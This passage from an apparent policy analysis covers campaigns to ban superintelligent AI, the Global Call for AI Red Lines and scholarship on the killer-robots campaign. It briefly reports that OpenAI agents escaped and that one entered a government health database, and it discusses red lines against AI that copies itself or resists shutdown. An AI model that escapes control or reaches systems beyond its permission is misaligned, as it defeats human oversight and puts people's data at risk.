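A mine ban still prevents many injuries even if some states refuse to join. But ControlAI holds that superintelligence could cause human extinction if anyone develops it, so a ban might achieve almost nothing if even one capable state stayed out. Canada was able to leave the CCW process and negotiate a mine treaty without the great powers, but that option seems unavailable for superintelligence.

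For this reason the campaigners model enforcement on nuclear weapons control. ControlAI (2026) wants a coalition that would treat superintelligence as a threat to national security and use inspections, sanctions and shared monitoring to stop it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), puts the United States and China at the head of the coalition. The nuclear model is flawed for this purpose because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five states it recognises as nuclear powers keep their weapons for the time being, whereas a superintelligence treaty could not exempt anyone.

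The preference for a bright line is the part of the case that disarmament history supports best. Campaigners against mines and blinding lasers won with demands that a newspaper reader could repeat. Regulation tuned to each new model requires someone to measure what the model can do and decide how much danger is acceptable, and at present that is mostly the developer. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, a newsletter article written with Miotti, pointed to a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assessed whether its models were too dangerous. OpenAI had just admitted that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level on its own scale. A legislator doesn't need to follow any of this to understand a ban. But superintelligence is a less familiar target than landmines were, because nobody has seen one.

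Unlike autonomous weapons, which the 2015 letter said need no rare materials, frontier AI models require huge numbers of specialised chips that only a few firms can manufacture, and they are trained in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. An inspector could count the chips and watch the buildings. Scher and colleagues therefore propose limiting the scale of training, and they make verification central because the parties would not trust each other.

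The humanitarian treaties are of little help on this point. The blinding-laser protocol set up no inspections, and the mine ban relies largely on governments' reports about themselves. Nuclear inspections of reactors and enrichment plants are a much closer precedent. Better methods could also let developers reach the same result with fewer chips, at smaller sites that are harder to find. Perhaps for that reason, Scher and colleagues would also outlaw research that advances towards superintelligence, though a research project must be easier to hide than a data centre. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

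The Canadian pledge acknowledges that many AI systems are benign, and MIRI's agreement would preserve access to current, safe applications. This lets campaigners deny that they oppose technology, and some clearly don't. Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer whom Huck profiled, was an astrophysics student who had started studying biology because she wanted to cure death. The blinding-laser ban is a precedent for keeping benign uses, since armies kept their rangefinders and targeting lasers. But those devices were separate from the blinding weapons, whereas the next profitable chatbot may be the same model as the next step towards superintelligence. Under a ban, people would keep the AI they have but forgo the better models that companies would otherwise have built, including any safe ones.

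### Banning something that does not exist

Opponents can object that nobody can ban something that does not exist. Diplomats raised versions of this objection against the first proposal to ban blinding lasers and against *Slaughterbots*.

The objection is legally weak because a ban can apply to what people are doing now. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit the development of superintelligence in Britain and restrict and monitor its precursors. Connor Leahy, who appeared before the Senate of Canada (2026) as ControlAI's US director, has called for an international agreement to restrict one precursor, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He did so before a committee of Canadian MPs, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

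Campaigners can also point to the early ban on blinding lasers, but it helps their case less than it seems to. An attempt to ban these weapons failed in the 1970s, when they still seemed remote. By 1995, when the ban was agreed, the lasers existed and negotiators knew what they were forbidding. This suggests that governments will ban a technology before it has many victims, but not while it still seems remote.

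Campaigners think that AI has reached this stage. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The case for acting early is stronger than it was for lasers. If states had waited until the late 1990s to ban blinding lasers, some soldiers would have lost their sight, but diplomats could still have negotiated a ban, as they did with mines after decades of injuries. If superintelligence is as dangerous as the campaigners believe, there may be nobody left to negotiate. This makes an early ban more important, but it doesn't make governments more likely to agree to one.

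### Briefing legislators

ControlAI's staff write to every lawmaker they can, ask for a meeting, explain the risk of extinction and ask for a public signature. Miotti thinks governments won't accept the downsides of a ban unless they understand the danger, and that virtually nobody was telling them about it when ControlAI started. The group began in Britain in late 2024 with cold outreach. By January 2026, with fewer than 15 staff, it had briefed more than 200 parliamentarians across several countries. About half of the British parliamentarians it met went on to sign.

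ControlAI also uses public pressure to influence lawmakers. More than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States have used its online tools to send their representatives over 160,000 messages. It also helped produce 14 videos with online creators who together had more than 20 million subscribers. ControlAI credits its campaign for two House of Lords debates on superintelligence and extinction.

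California Insider reported that the number of British supporters passed 100 in December 2025, including members of both Houses of Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Fortune (2026) reported that there were more than 125 by July 2026, and that Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, was leading the campaign. That is striking for such a small organisation, although well over 1,500 people sit in those chambers. The lawmakers who agree to a meeting are also probably more open to persuasion than those who don't.

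By signing the British version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, these lawmakers recognised superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, but they asked the government only for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", not for a ban. The 125 signatories therefore shouldn't all be counted as supporters of prohibition, though some, like Browne, are. The government had not granted even this milder request by December 2025, when it was still saying that existing rules were enough, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*.

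The Canadian campaign, which ControlAI launched in June 2026, is bolder. Its supporters say Canada should negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI* reports that more than 30 MPs and senators from several parties backed this at the launch, days before the government published its national AI strategy. They included Steven Guilbeault and Jonathan Wilkinson, both former Liberal ministers.

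A single party seems to account for more than half of the Canadian supporters. ControlAI displays only 13 names, and one of them, Martin Champoux, signed on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois MPs. ControlAI says that it briefed more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators in just over nine months. On these figures, about one in four signed, compared with one in two in Britain. The stronger demand may have put some legislators off, or the Canadian campaign may have been newer. Either way, there is no evidence here that a ban is easier to sell to legislators than regulation, as it should be if the argument for a bright line is right.

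In September 2026 ControlAI moved from pledges to legislation. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence that ControlAI had drafted with the help of a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg. The bill would also have Britain start leading negotiations for an international agreement. By then, both Britain and the United States had bills to ban superintelligence (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would create an agency to enforce the ban, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office.

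Sobel's bill is unlikely to pass because it is a private member's bill, one the government did not propose. Parliament gives such bills very little time, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains. MPs often introduce them to raise awareness, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Sobel hoped his bill would force the government to face the threat, and he wanted Britain to put AI safety on the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

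### Marches, hunger strikes and blockades

Two people came to PauseAI's first protest in Britain, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023: its organiser, Alistair Stewart, and Joseph Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK. In *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), Miller says the group grew steadily for three years and then "suddenly last week it has all completely changed". Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI researchers earnestly believed their work could kill everyone. Within days, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's campaign.

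Far fewer of them marched. On 21 November 2026, PauseAI's supporters walked from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street with placards calling AI the stupidest way to die. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put the crowd at around 1,000, while Anadolu Agency's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* described hundreds. Either figure is small for a London demonstration. The timing suggests that one insider's resignation recruited more people than three years of protest had, though PauseAI gave them a group to join.

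Stop AI prefers physical obstruction. On 22 February 2025 its members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could continue protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, but they refused, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. One of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, told reporters before a court hearing that November that the group saw a credible risk of human extinction "within the next one to three years", KQED reported.

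Police had arrested several Stop AI members since 2024, but Kaufmyn was the first to stand trial in San Francisco, according to Gazetteer SF. A jury convicted her in 2026, and in August, aged 69, she went to jail to serve the remaining week or so of a 14-day sentence. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) called her the first person jailed for protesting against AI. Her co-defendant Guido Reichstadter had fasted for about a month outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in September 2025, and other activists held a shorter hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London.

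Others have taken up the same methods. In August 2026 thirteen students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before officers removed them (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

This leaves a rough division of labour. ControlAI needs legislators to regard a ban as a respectable security policy, so it offers them endorsements from former defence ministers and a short text to sign. PauseAI shows them that some voters care enough to turn up. Stop AI's members show how seriously they take the danger by how much they are willing to suffer for their cause, and they attract reporters who wouldn't cover a briefing.

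There is little sign that the AI groups planned this arrangement, and it isn't clear that the blockades help the briefings. The district attorney said the verdict rejected the idea "that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". She, at least, saw the chained door as the threat to public safety, rather than anything inside the building.

Larger organisations have now joined the protests, and they bring other concerns. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* listed the union National Nurses United, the consumer group Public Citizen and the climate group Sunrise Movement among the partners for a walkout on 20 October 2026. Protesters outside OpenAI that day wanted a freeze on rapid AI development and more thoughtful regulation from Congress, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). On 5 December, Extinction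 Rebellion and Pull the Plug led hundreds of people through London, and the growth of data centres was one of their main complaints. These alliances bring more people to the campaign for a ban, but they also make it harder for ministers to tell how many protesters came because of superintelligence.

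## The case for red lines on particular uses and behaviours

Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence are asking governments to give up a technology. Other advocates think red lines are more realistic. These would prohibit a short list of dangerous practices, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons or building systems that copy themselves, and leave the rest of AI alone. Many people, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell, support both demands. PauseAI has endorsed red lines but also wants work on AGI to stop.

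### The Global Call

On 22 September 2025, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a UN meeting in New York. Its organisers were the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris; The Future Society, which advises governments on AI; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley. Their press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reported signatures from more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations. The campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, later listed over 300 people and 90 organisations.

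The organisers wanted influence with diplomats more than a large number of signatures. Only people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement" may sign. Signatories include former presidents of Colombia, Ireland and Peru, and Ahmet Üzümcü, former head of the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, signed as individuals. China is better represented than in most Western campaigns, with several professors from Tsinghua University, two Beijing institutes and the AI developer Z.ai. No leading American developer signed as a company, as Z.ai did.

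The signatories ask governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers define a red line as a prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that is "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". They want a treaty with a clear list of prohibitions, an auditable way to verify compliance, and an independent body to oversee it. National regulators would license advanced systems, audit them and punish violations. An international technical body, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspectors, would test whether systems from any country complied.

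The Call does not mention extinction. In *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, a post and discussion on the web forum LessWrong, the organisers explained that the word would have stopped most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. They wrote about losing "meaningful human control" instead, because that would come before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction. ControlAI, by contrast, briefs lawmakers on extinction directly. The organisers' suggested red lines also leave out superintelligence. When a reader asked why, the answer was that a line against self-improvement would cover the systems that lead to superintelligence.

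### Lines on use and lines on behaviour

The Call contains no specific red lines. Its website suggests ten, but the organisers do not endorse any of them and expect scientists and diplomats to settle the wording.

| Suggested prohibition | Kind | Precedent the organisers cite |
|---|---|---|
| Giving AI authority over nuclear launches | Use | US–China agreement, 2024 |
| Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Use | None |
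| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Use | UNESCO recommendation, 2021 |
| AI that deceives people into thinking it is human | Use | None |
| AI-made child abuse material and hidden manipulation of minors | Use | None |
| Mass manipulation by AI more persuasive than human experts | Use | None |
| Uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Behaviour | OpenAI's own safety rules |
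| Deploying AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | Biological and chemical weapons treaties |
| AI that copies or greatly improves itself without permission | Behaviour | Statement by Chinese and Western scientists, 2024 |
| AI that people cannot shut down at once if they lose control of it | Behaviour | Universal Guidelines for AI, 2018 |

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, uses surveillance to explain the difference between red lines on use and red lines on behaviour. Under a red line on use, the police may own a system that can follow people through a city, but they may not use it for that. Under a red line on behaviour, the developer must build a system that refuses to track people for anyone, even a householder who only wants to watch the street for burglars, and that keeps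 refusing when users try to trick it.

Only the red lines on use resemble a weapons treaty. Such a treaty binds the people who have the weapon, and they can comply by deciding not to use it. A violation is therefore somebody's choice, and campaigners know whom to shame. But an AI system might cross a line on behaviour, for example by copying itself, even though nobody at the company wanted it to. The OECD article fairly compares lines on behaviour to the safeguards that prevent nuclear meltdowns and plane crashes. Engineers who let a reactor melt down may have been negligent, but they could not have learned from stigma how to build a safer one.

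Even red lines on use differ from most weapons bans, because they leave the technology available. A government that had promised not to use AI for surveillance could break that promise immediately, without the time and factories it would need to replace destroyed landmines. France and Germany wanted a similar rule for lasers, prohibiting blinding as a method of warfare, but the states negotiating in 1995 preferred to ban a type of weapon.

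The organisers' categories are also a little untidy. They put cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction under behaviour, but the proposed rules are mostly about what companies may release, and a company could comply by testing a dangerous model and keeping it in-house. The red line on children goes beyond prohibition, since it would require developers to assess their products' effect on children's rights before release and to monitor those products afterwards. The organisers added this line and the one on mass manipulation after the launch. If the list keeps growing like this, it will look increasingly like ordinary AI regulation.

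Lines on behaviour might also restrict the technology much more than the organisers' language suggests. The OECD article proposes that developers prove in advance that a system will stay within the lines. It says the developers of today's large language models "probably cannot" do this, because nobody understands well enough how the models work and users keep finding ways round their safeguards. It therefore calls for developers to find designs whose safety they can demonstrate. Until they did, a strict line on behaviour would keep most frontier models off the market, which would be close to the pause that other campaigners want.

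### Precedents and earlier lists

The organisers link their demand to older treaties, as the landmine campaigners did. In the press release they mention biological weapons and human cloning. On the website they add the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the High Seas Treaty, and argue from these examples that rivals can cooperate even at the height of a cold war.

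Some of these precedents are weak. The UN's 2005 text on cloning is a non-binding declaration. The Biological Weapons Convention had no means of verification, and the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret weapons programme after signing it, as a reader pointed out under the LessWrong post. The organisers replied that they knew this history and had included enforcement and verification in the Call because of it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which they added to the list after the launch, is a stronger precedent. Its inspectors have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes.

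The Mine Ban Treaty and the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons were also later additions, which the organisers cite to show that middle powers and campaign groups can make binding law without the largest military powers. This approach could work for some red lines on use, since a country can forbid its own police to score citizens regardless of what the United States or China does. It is much less promising for a red line against self-replication, because most of the companies that might cross it are American or Chinese.

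Several groups had drawn up lists of red lines for AI before 2025. In 2021 all 193 UNESCO member states adopted a recommendation that calls for prohibiting social scoring and mass surveillance, although some of them practise mass surveillance. In 2024 scientists from China and the West agreed on several red lines at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), including one against systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show by tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems would not cross the lines. The group also wanted developers and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

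The European Union's AI Act bans AI that manipulates people subliminally or exploits their vulnerabilities, along with public social scoring, indiscriminate sorting of people by biometric data and some live facial recognition. These are the best-known binding red lines, and they all cover how people use AI. Red lines on how AI systems themselves behave exist mainly in scientists' statements and company policies.

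Companies have set their own red lines in policies they can rewrite. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced. The organisers of the Call object that nothing stops a company from setting its thresholds too high or not setting any, so careful companies fall behind less careful competitors. OpenAI's policy is to halt development of a model with "critical" hacking abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI decides which safeguards are adequate.

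A company can more easily maintain a red line on use because it can write that line into a contract. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War.

### Agreement on the worst cases

CeSIA's director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, gave the main argument for red lines at the launch. He said that if countries cannot agree on what they want to do with AI, they must "at least agree ..." (as quoted in HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025)). Governments that disagree about jobs, censorship or who should lead in AI could still share an interest in avoiding disasters that would cross their borders. The organisers approvingly call red lines the lowest common denominator.

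There is some evidence for such an overlap. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, must control nuclear weapons. When the UN Security Council debated AI two days after the Call's launch, China and France spoke against weapons that kill without human control, although the United States rejected "centralized global governance" of AI. CeSIA has since analysed politicians' statements on AI in nearly 200,000 documents from 19 countries and international organisations. Segerie reports in *Charbel-Raphaël's Shortform* on LessWrong that about 40 per cent of the statements express concern and 20 per cent optimism. Loss of control is the fourth most discussed risk and comes up in both China and the United States, but American politicians mention international cooperation much less often than Chinese ones.

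But governments gave up little in these agreements. Neither nuclear power is known to have wanted AI to decide on a launch. Autonomous weapons are a harder test, because several armed forces do want them. Governments have discussed a red line on these weapons since 2013 and know it better than any other on the list, yet in November 2026 they agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument that might not be binding. This suggests that agreement doesn't come easily even on the worst cases. Governments may fear runaway AI more than they fear killer robots, but they would also lose more by banning the models that might get out of control.

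The main objection is that everybody could sign red lines this vague without complying with them. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, told Segerie that "none of these lines seem very red to me". His example was António Guterres's statement to the Security Council that AI must never lower the barriers to obtaining prohibited weapons. Habryka thought current models had already crossed this line, since they give at least a little help with biological weapons. Taken literally, the line would require halting all AI development immediately, which Guterres presumably did not intend.

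Segerie answered that this was Guterres's line, not the campaign's. He wrote that the Call was deliberately broad, that the exact wording had to be negotiated, and that including a specific line would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". Even the core team could not agree on wording, and Segerie thought some of the candidates would do more harm than good.

This explains well enough how the organisers won over so many eminent people, but it also means Habryka is largely right. The signatories agreed that there should be red lines without agreeing where to draw them. Everyone who joined the landmine campaign knew what a mine was, even though the campaigners could also be vague about details.

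The organisers argue more convincingly that negotiators can make a line precise later. No natural boundary separates an acceptable risk of a nuclear accident from an unacceptable one, so regulators pick a number. Technical bodies could do the same for AI. The chemical weapons inspectorate started on this in March 2026 by listing ways AI could help people misuse chemistry.

The campaign has tried to narrow its own list as well. Its organisers held six workshops in five countries and report that the same six areas of risk came up independently each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The organisers had invited the participants to discuss red lines, so the overlap is not very surprising. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on one of these meetings, adds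 chapters on critical infrastructure and on human rights and justice. People who agree on these areas may still disagree about every prohibition within them. In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents had escaped, Segerie himself wrote that it was time to write the red lines "more clearly".

### What came of the deadline

The organisers' plan was always less ambitious than the Call. The signatories wanted working red lines by the end of 2026, but the plan on the website ends with a UN resolution or ministerial statement that would only start negotiations. Before that, governments were supposed to endorse some initial red lines at an AI summit in India in February and list clear, verifiable ones at the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July.

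The Dialogue met in Geneva, but there is no sign that it or the Indian summit produced an agreed list. When Guterres looked back on the Dialogue in November, he pointed out that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion of AI before, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

On 7 September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called on governments to agree on red lines and set up independent verification of AI safety (Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026). He directed the call at countries that host AI companies or are part of their supply chains, and promised to write to the companies himself.

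On 22 September, exactly a year after the launch of the Call, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission published a joint statement. The signatories included Germany's Friedrich Merz, Canada's Mark Carney and the prime ministers of Australia, Spain and Singapore. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, they called for companies to be required to test models before release and let outside experts assess them, and for governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crossed agreed thresholds.

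These countries are the closest thing frontier AI has to the coalitions that sponsored earlier treaties. Unlike those coalitions, they did not ask for a ban. They proposed a meeting in response to a dangerous new capability, which the Call would already have forbidden. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, although Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement while Britain chairs the G20.

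Donald Trump told the General Assembly on the same day that the United States would have no part in a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI and meant to promote the technology, not hold it back, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). A week later, after a meeting at the White House, technology executives signed an accord that Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) described as "morally binding".

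AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN general debate, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September, France chaired the Security Council's first meeting on the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the possibility that people lose control of it. Charbel-Raphaël wrote that French officials wanted the world to govern frontier AI as it had governed nuclear technology after 1945. He gave CeSIA some of the credit for the initiative but said many others had worked on it.

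Events probably helped at least as much as advocacy. Days before the meeting, the UN's scientific panel had reported on the escape of OpenAI's agents. On the day itself, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database. Even so, the American representative, Michael Kratsios, warned that international talks must not "drift toward global governance".

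The United States was more willing to deal with China directly. The two countries reached a narrow arrangement on AI incidents in September. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). His treasury secretary said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. That would be a red line on use, but Voice of America found no written statement of this agreement.

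These talks probably matter more for red lines on behaviour than anything the 21 countries can do without the two powers. Коммерсантъ's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026) reported a similar view from AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford University, which concluded that month that rules to deal with the risks of AI are possible only if the United States and China cooperate.

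Guterres made a last attempt on 23 November, five weeks before leaving office, at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown. He asked states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risk and, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), to finish it within a year. His outline covers common approaches to testing, transparency, independent evaluation and help for poorer countries. It includes versions of the verification and oversight that the Call's organisers wanted, but no list of prohibitions. Guterres did repeat that he wanted a ban on autonomous weapons.

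The summit's own Call to Action was mainly about investment in AI in the Global South, but Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, thought small states should buy a company's models only if they could cut them off in an emergency. A country could insist on this without waiting for a treaty, provided the company was still willing to sell on those terms.

Several EU ministers called for a global agreement on AI safety in remarks to Politico on 1 December, summarised in Хартия'97's *В ЕС предложили заключить глобальное соглашение о безопасности ИИ* (2026). Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, wanted the EU to take a common position and propose the agreement itself. Poland's representative, Dariusz Standerski, replied in effect that law would not be enough and Europe also needed investment and automatic defences against cyberattacks. The ministers were speaking for themselves, and they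 were still discussing who should start the negotiations with 30 days left before the Call's deadline.

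## The case for changing the playbook: what disarmament scholars learned from killer robots

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence and supporters of red lines both borrow from the campaign against killer robots. Some scholars who want autonomous weapons restrained think that campaign itself borrowed badly from earlier ones. Rosert and Sauer argued this in 2020. Their criticism was friendly, since Sauer belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, one of the campaign's founding members. Anzhelika Solovyeva and Nik Hynek of Charles University in Prague published a harsher version of the argument in 2023.

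### Three campaigns compared

Rosert and Sauer asked how states might come to adopt a binding rule on autonomous weapons. They compared the campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and killer robots on three groups of tactics: how campaigners describe the problem, whom they mobilise or put under pressure, and which forum they choose. They picked lasers and mines because people in the debate constantly cite them as parallels, and because states had banned blinding lasers inside the CCW and landmines outside it. A feature that both successful campaigns shared and the killer-robots campaign lacked might help explain why that campaign was struggling.

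They mainly criticised how the three campaigns described the problem and which forum the campaigns chose. They had little complaint about the people involved. All three campaigns had recruited experts, established organisations and some governments, and this seemed to help.

Mines and blinding lasers are types of weapon, but autonomy is a function that engineers can add, in varying degrees, to almost any weapon. The same system may choose its own targets on some occasions and wait for an operator's command on others, and an autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely piloted one. This makes it harder to draw the clear line that stigma needs. The CCW also isn't designed to regulate a function. Løvold (2026) points out in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that each of the CCW's five protocols covers a specific category of weapon.

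Autonomous weapons also cause no distinctive injury. Mines take off limbs and laser weapons blind people, but an autonomous weapon could fire bullets or drop bombs, so its victims would have the same wounds as other casualties of war. When Rosert and Sauer wrote, there were no photographs of victims and no figures showing a global crisis.

The name "killer robots" partly made up for this by attracting attention. But it also made the weapons sound like science fiction, so opponents of a ban could dismiss the Geneva talks as speculation about the future. The same impression had stalled the first attempt to ban blinding lasers. For autonomous weapons, the impression was also somewhat misleading, because Rosert and Sauer counted at least one weapon already in service as fully autonomous. That weapon, the Israeli Harpy, circles over an area and attacks on its own when it finds a target.

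Finally, they criticized the campaign's main legal argument, that a machine cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. Unlike a landmine, a computer might eventually be able to. Technical progress could make autonomous weapons at least as lawful as remotely operated ones, and even some opponents accept that armies could now use them lawfully in limited circumstances. A campaign that depends on the weapons being indiscriminate would therefore become less persuasive whenever engineers improved them.

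Each of these criticisms is persuasive, but Rosert and Sauer admit that their comparison can't show which matters most. Their framework also focuses on what campaigners do and gives less attention to the weapon's appeal. They do note that autonomous weapons need fewer people, keep working when an enemy jams communications, and react faster than any human operator. Blinding lasers offered armies no comparable advantages.

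### Human dignity, human control and majority votes

Rosert and Sauer recommended three changes. The first was to argue from human dignity. They wanted campaigners to say that letting a machine decide whether someone lives or dies treats that person as an object, even when the machine picks the right target. Better sensors wouldn't remove that objection, and Rosert and Sauer expected the public to react to it more viscerally than to a legal argument.

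Second, campaigners should seek a positive obligation (a duty to do something) instead of a ban on an object. Governments would write into the law of war that people must keep meaningful control over the use of force. The campaign group Article 36 had introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", which Rosert and Sauer found useful but still fuzzy. Negotiators wouldn't need to agree on what a killer robot is, because the duty would apply to every weapon, including designs nobody has thought of yet.

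The third change was to challenge the consensus rule. Consensus is a tradition in Geneva, but the convention doesn't strictly require it, so campaigners could lobby for majority voting instead of taking the issue elsewhere. Rosert and Sauer thought it was too early to move the talks out of the convention. Norway and Canada, which had led the breakaway talks on cluster munitions and mines, were fairly quiet on autonomous weapons, and no other "champion state" had come forward.

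### Stigma without a rule

Solovyeva and Hynek (2023), in *When stigmatization does not work*, asked why ten years of campaigning had not produced a treaty. They do not oppose a ban, but they argue that the campaign alarmed people too much. Security scholars use "securitization" to mean presenting an issue as an existential threat that calls for emergency measures. Solovyeva and Hynek call it over-securitization when campaigners, deliberately or not, make a problem look far more urgent than it would in a debate among experts. This can create a strong stigma that never becomes a rule.

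They think this happens in two ways. One, which they call hybridization, comes from widening the coalition. Scientists, officials, journalists and companies join in and start speaking for the cause, and the original campaigners lose control of what it says. Solovyeva and Hynek collected the contradictions that followed:

- Human Rights Watch's definition of a killer robot was broad enough to include systems that attack only equipment, while Amnesty International's covered weapons that attack people.
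- The peace group PAX wrote that killer robots did not exist yet, but a website supporting the same cause said they were already here.
- Some scientists wanted to ban weapons controlled by AI, whereas the ICRC said that an autonomous weapon need not contain any.

Russia told the CCW in 2017 that the lack of working examples of autonomous weapons was the main problem in the discussion. China said a year later that many countries doubted such weapons existed, and asked to discuss their technical characteristics before anything else.

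The other way is grafting, a term that Solovyeva and Hynek take from Price but use more loosely. For them, it includes attaching an issue to anything people already fear, even a film, and journalists can do this without the campaigners' consent. Stuart Russell told a Canadian interviewer that he had "failed miserably" to stop the press from using pictures of the Terminator. Christopher Ford, a senior American arms control official, used the film comparison to his advantage. If "killer robots" meant machines like those in the film, he asked, "who wouldn't be opposed to them?" He added that the world was hardly moving towards such machines.

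Campaigners also linked autonomous weapons to racial and sexual bias in algorithms, to weapons of mass destruction and to the laser ban. Solovyeva and Hynek think each link gave opponents something to rebut. The United States, for example, answered the general fear of AI by arguing that the same technology could make strikes more accurate and spare civilians. Solovyeva and Hynek suggest a quieter debate among experts that aims for the least that all sides can agree on.

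Solovyeva and Hynek show convincingly that supporters contradicted one another and that opponents took advantage. It is less clear that Russia or the United States would have accepted a treaty if everyone had used the same definition. They chose their quotations to illustrate an argument, and they don't claim that it applies widely. A broad coalition can't by itself make a campaign fail, since the landmine campaign eventually had more than a thousand member organisations, several times as many as the campaign against killer robots. They answer that breadth does harm only when the weapon is complicated and already familiar from films.

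Some evidence also suggests that the name did little harm with the public. In an American survey described on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, 500 people were asked about "autonomous weapons" and another 500 about "killer robots". The wording made almost no difference, and most people opposed the weapons either way. But the survey can't show how the name affected diplomats, the group both pairs of scholars worried about.

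### What happened after 2020

Defenders of the campaign can reply that it has persuaded most of the world. Thirty states had backed a ban in early 2020. UNA-UK, the British association that supports the UN, reported that 67 wanted a binding instrument by December 2021, and by November 2026 about a hundred did. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) put the figure at 130 in August 2026, perhaps because it included statements made in any forum.

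On this view, the consensus rule and the opposition of a few powerful states caused the failure. UNA-UK reported that in 2021 a small group including Britain, India, Russia and the United States used the rule to block progress. The Review Conference of November 2026 ended in much the same way.

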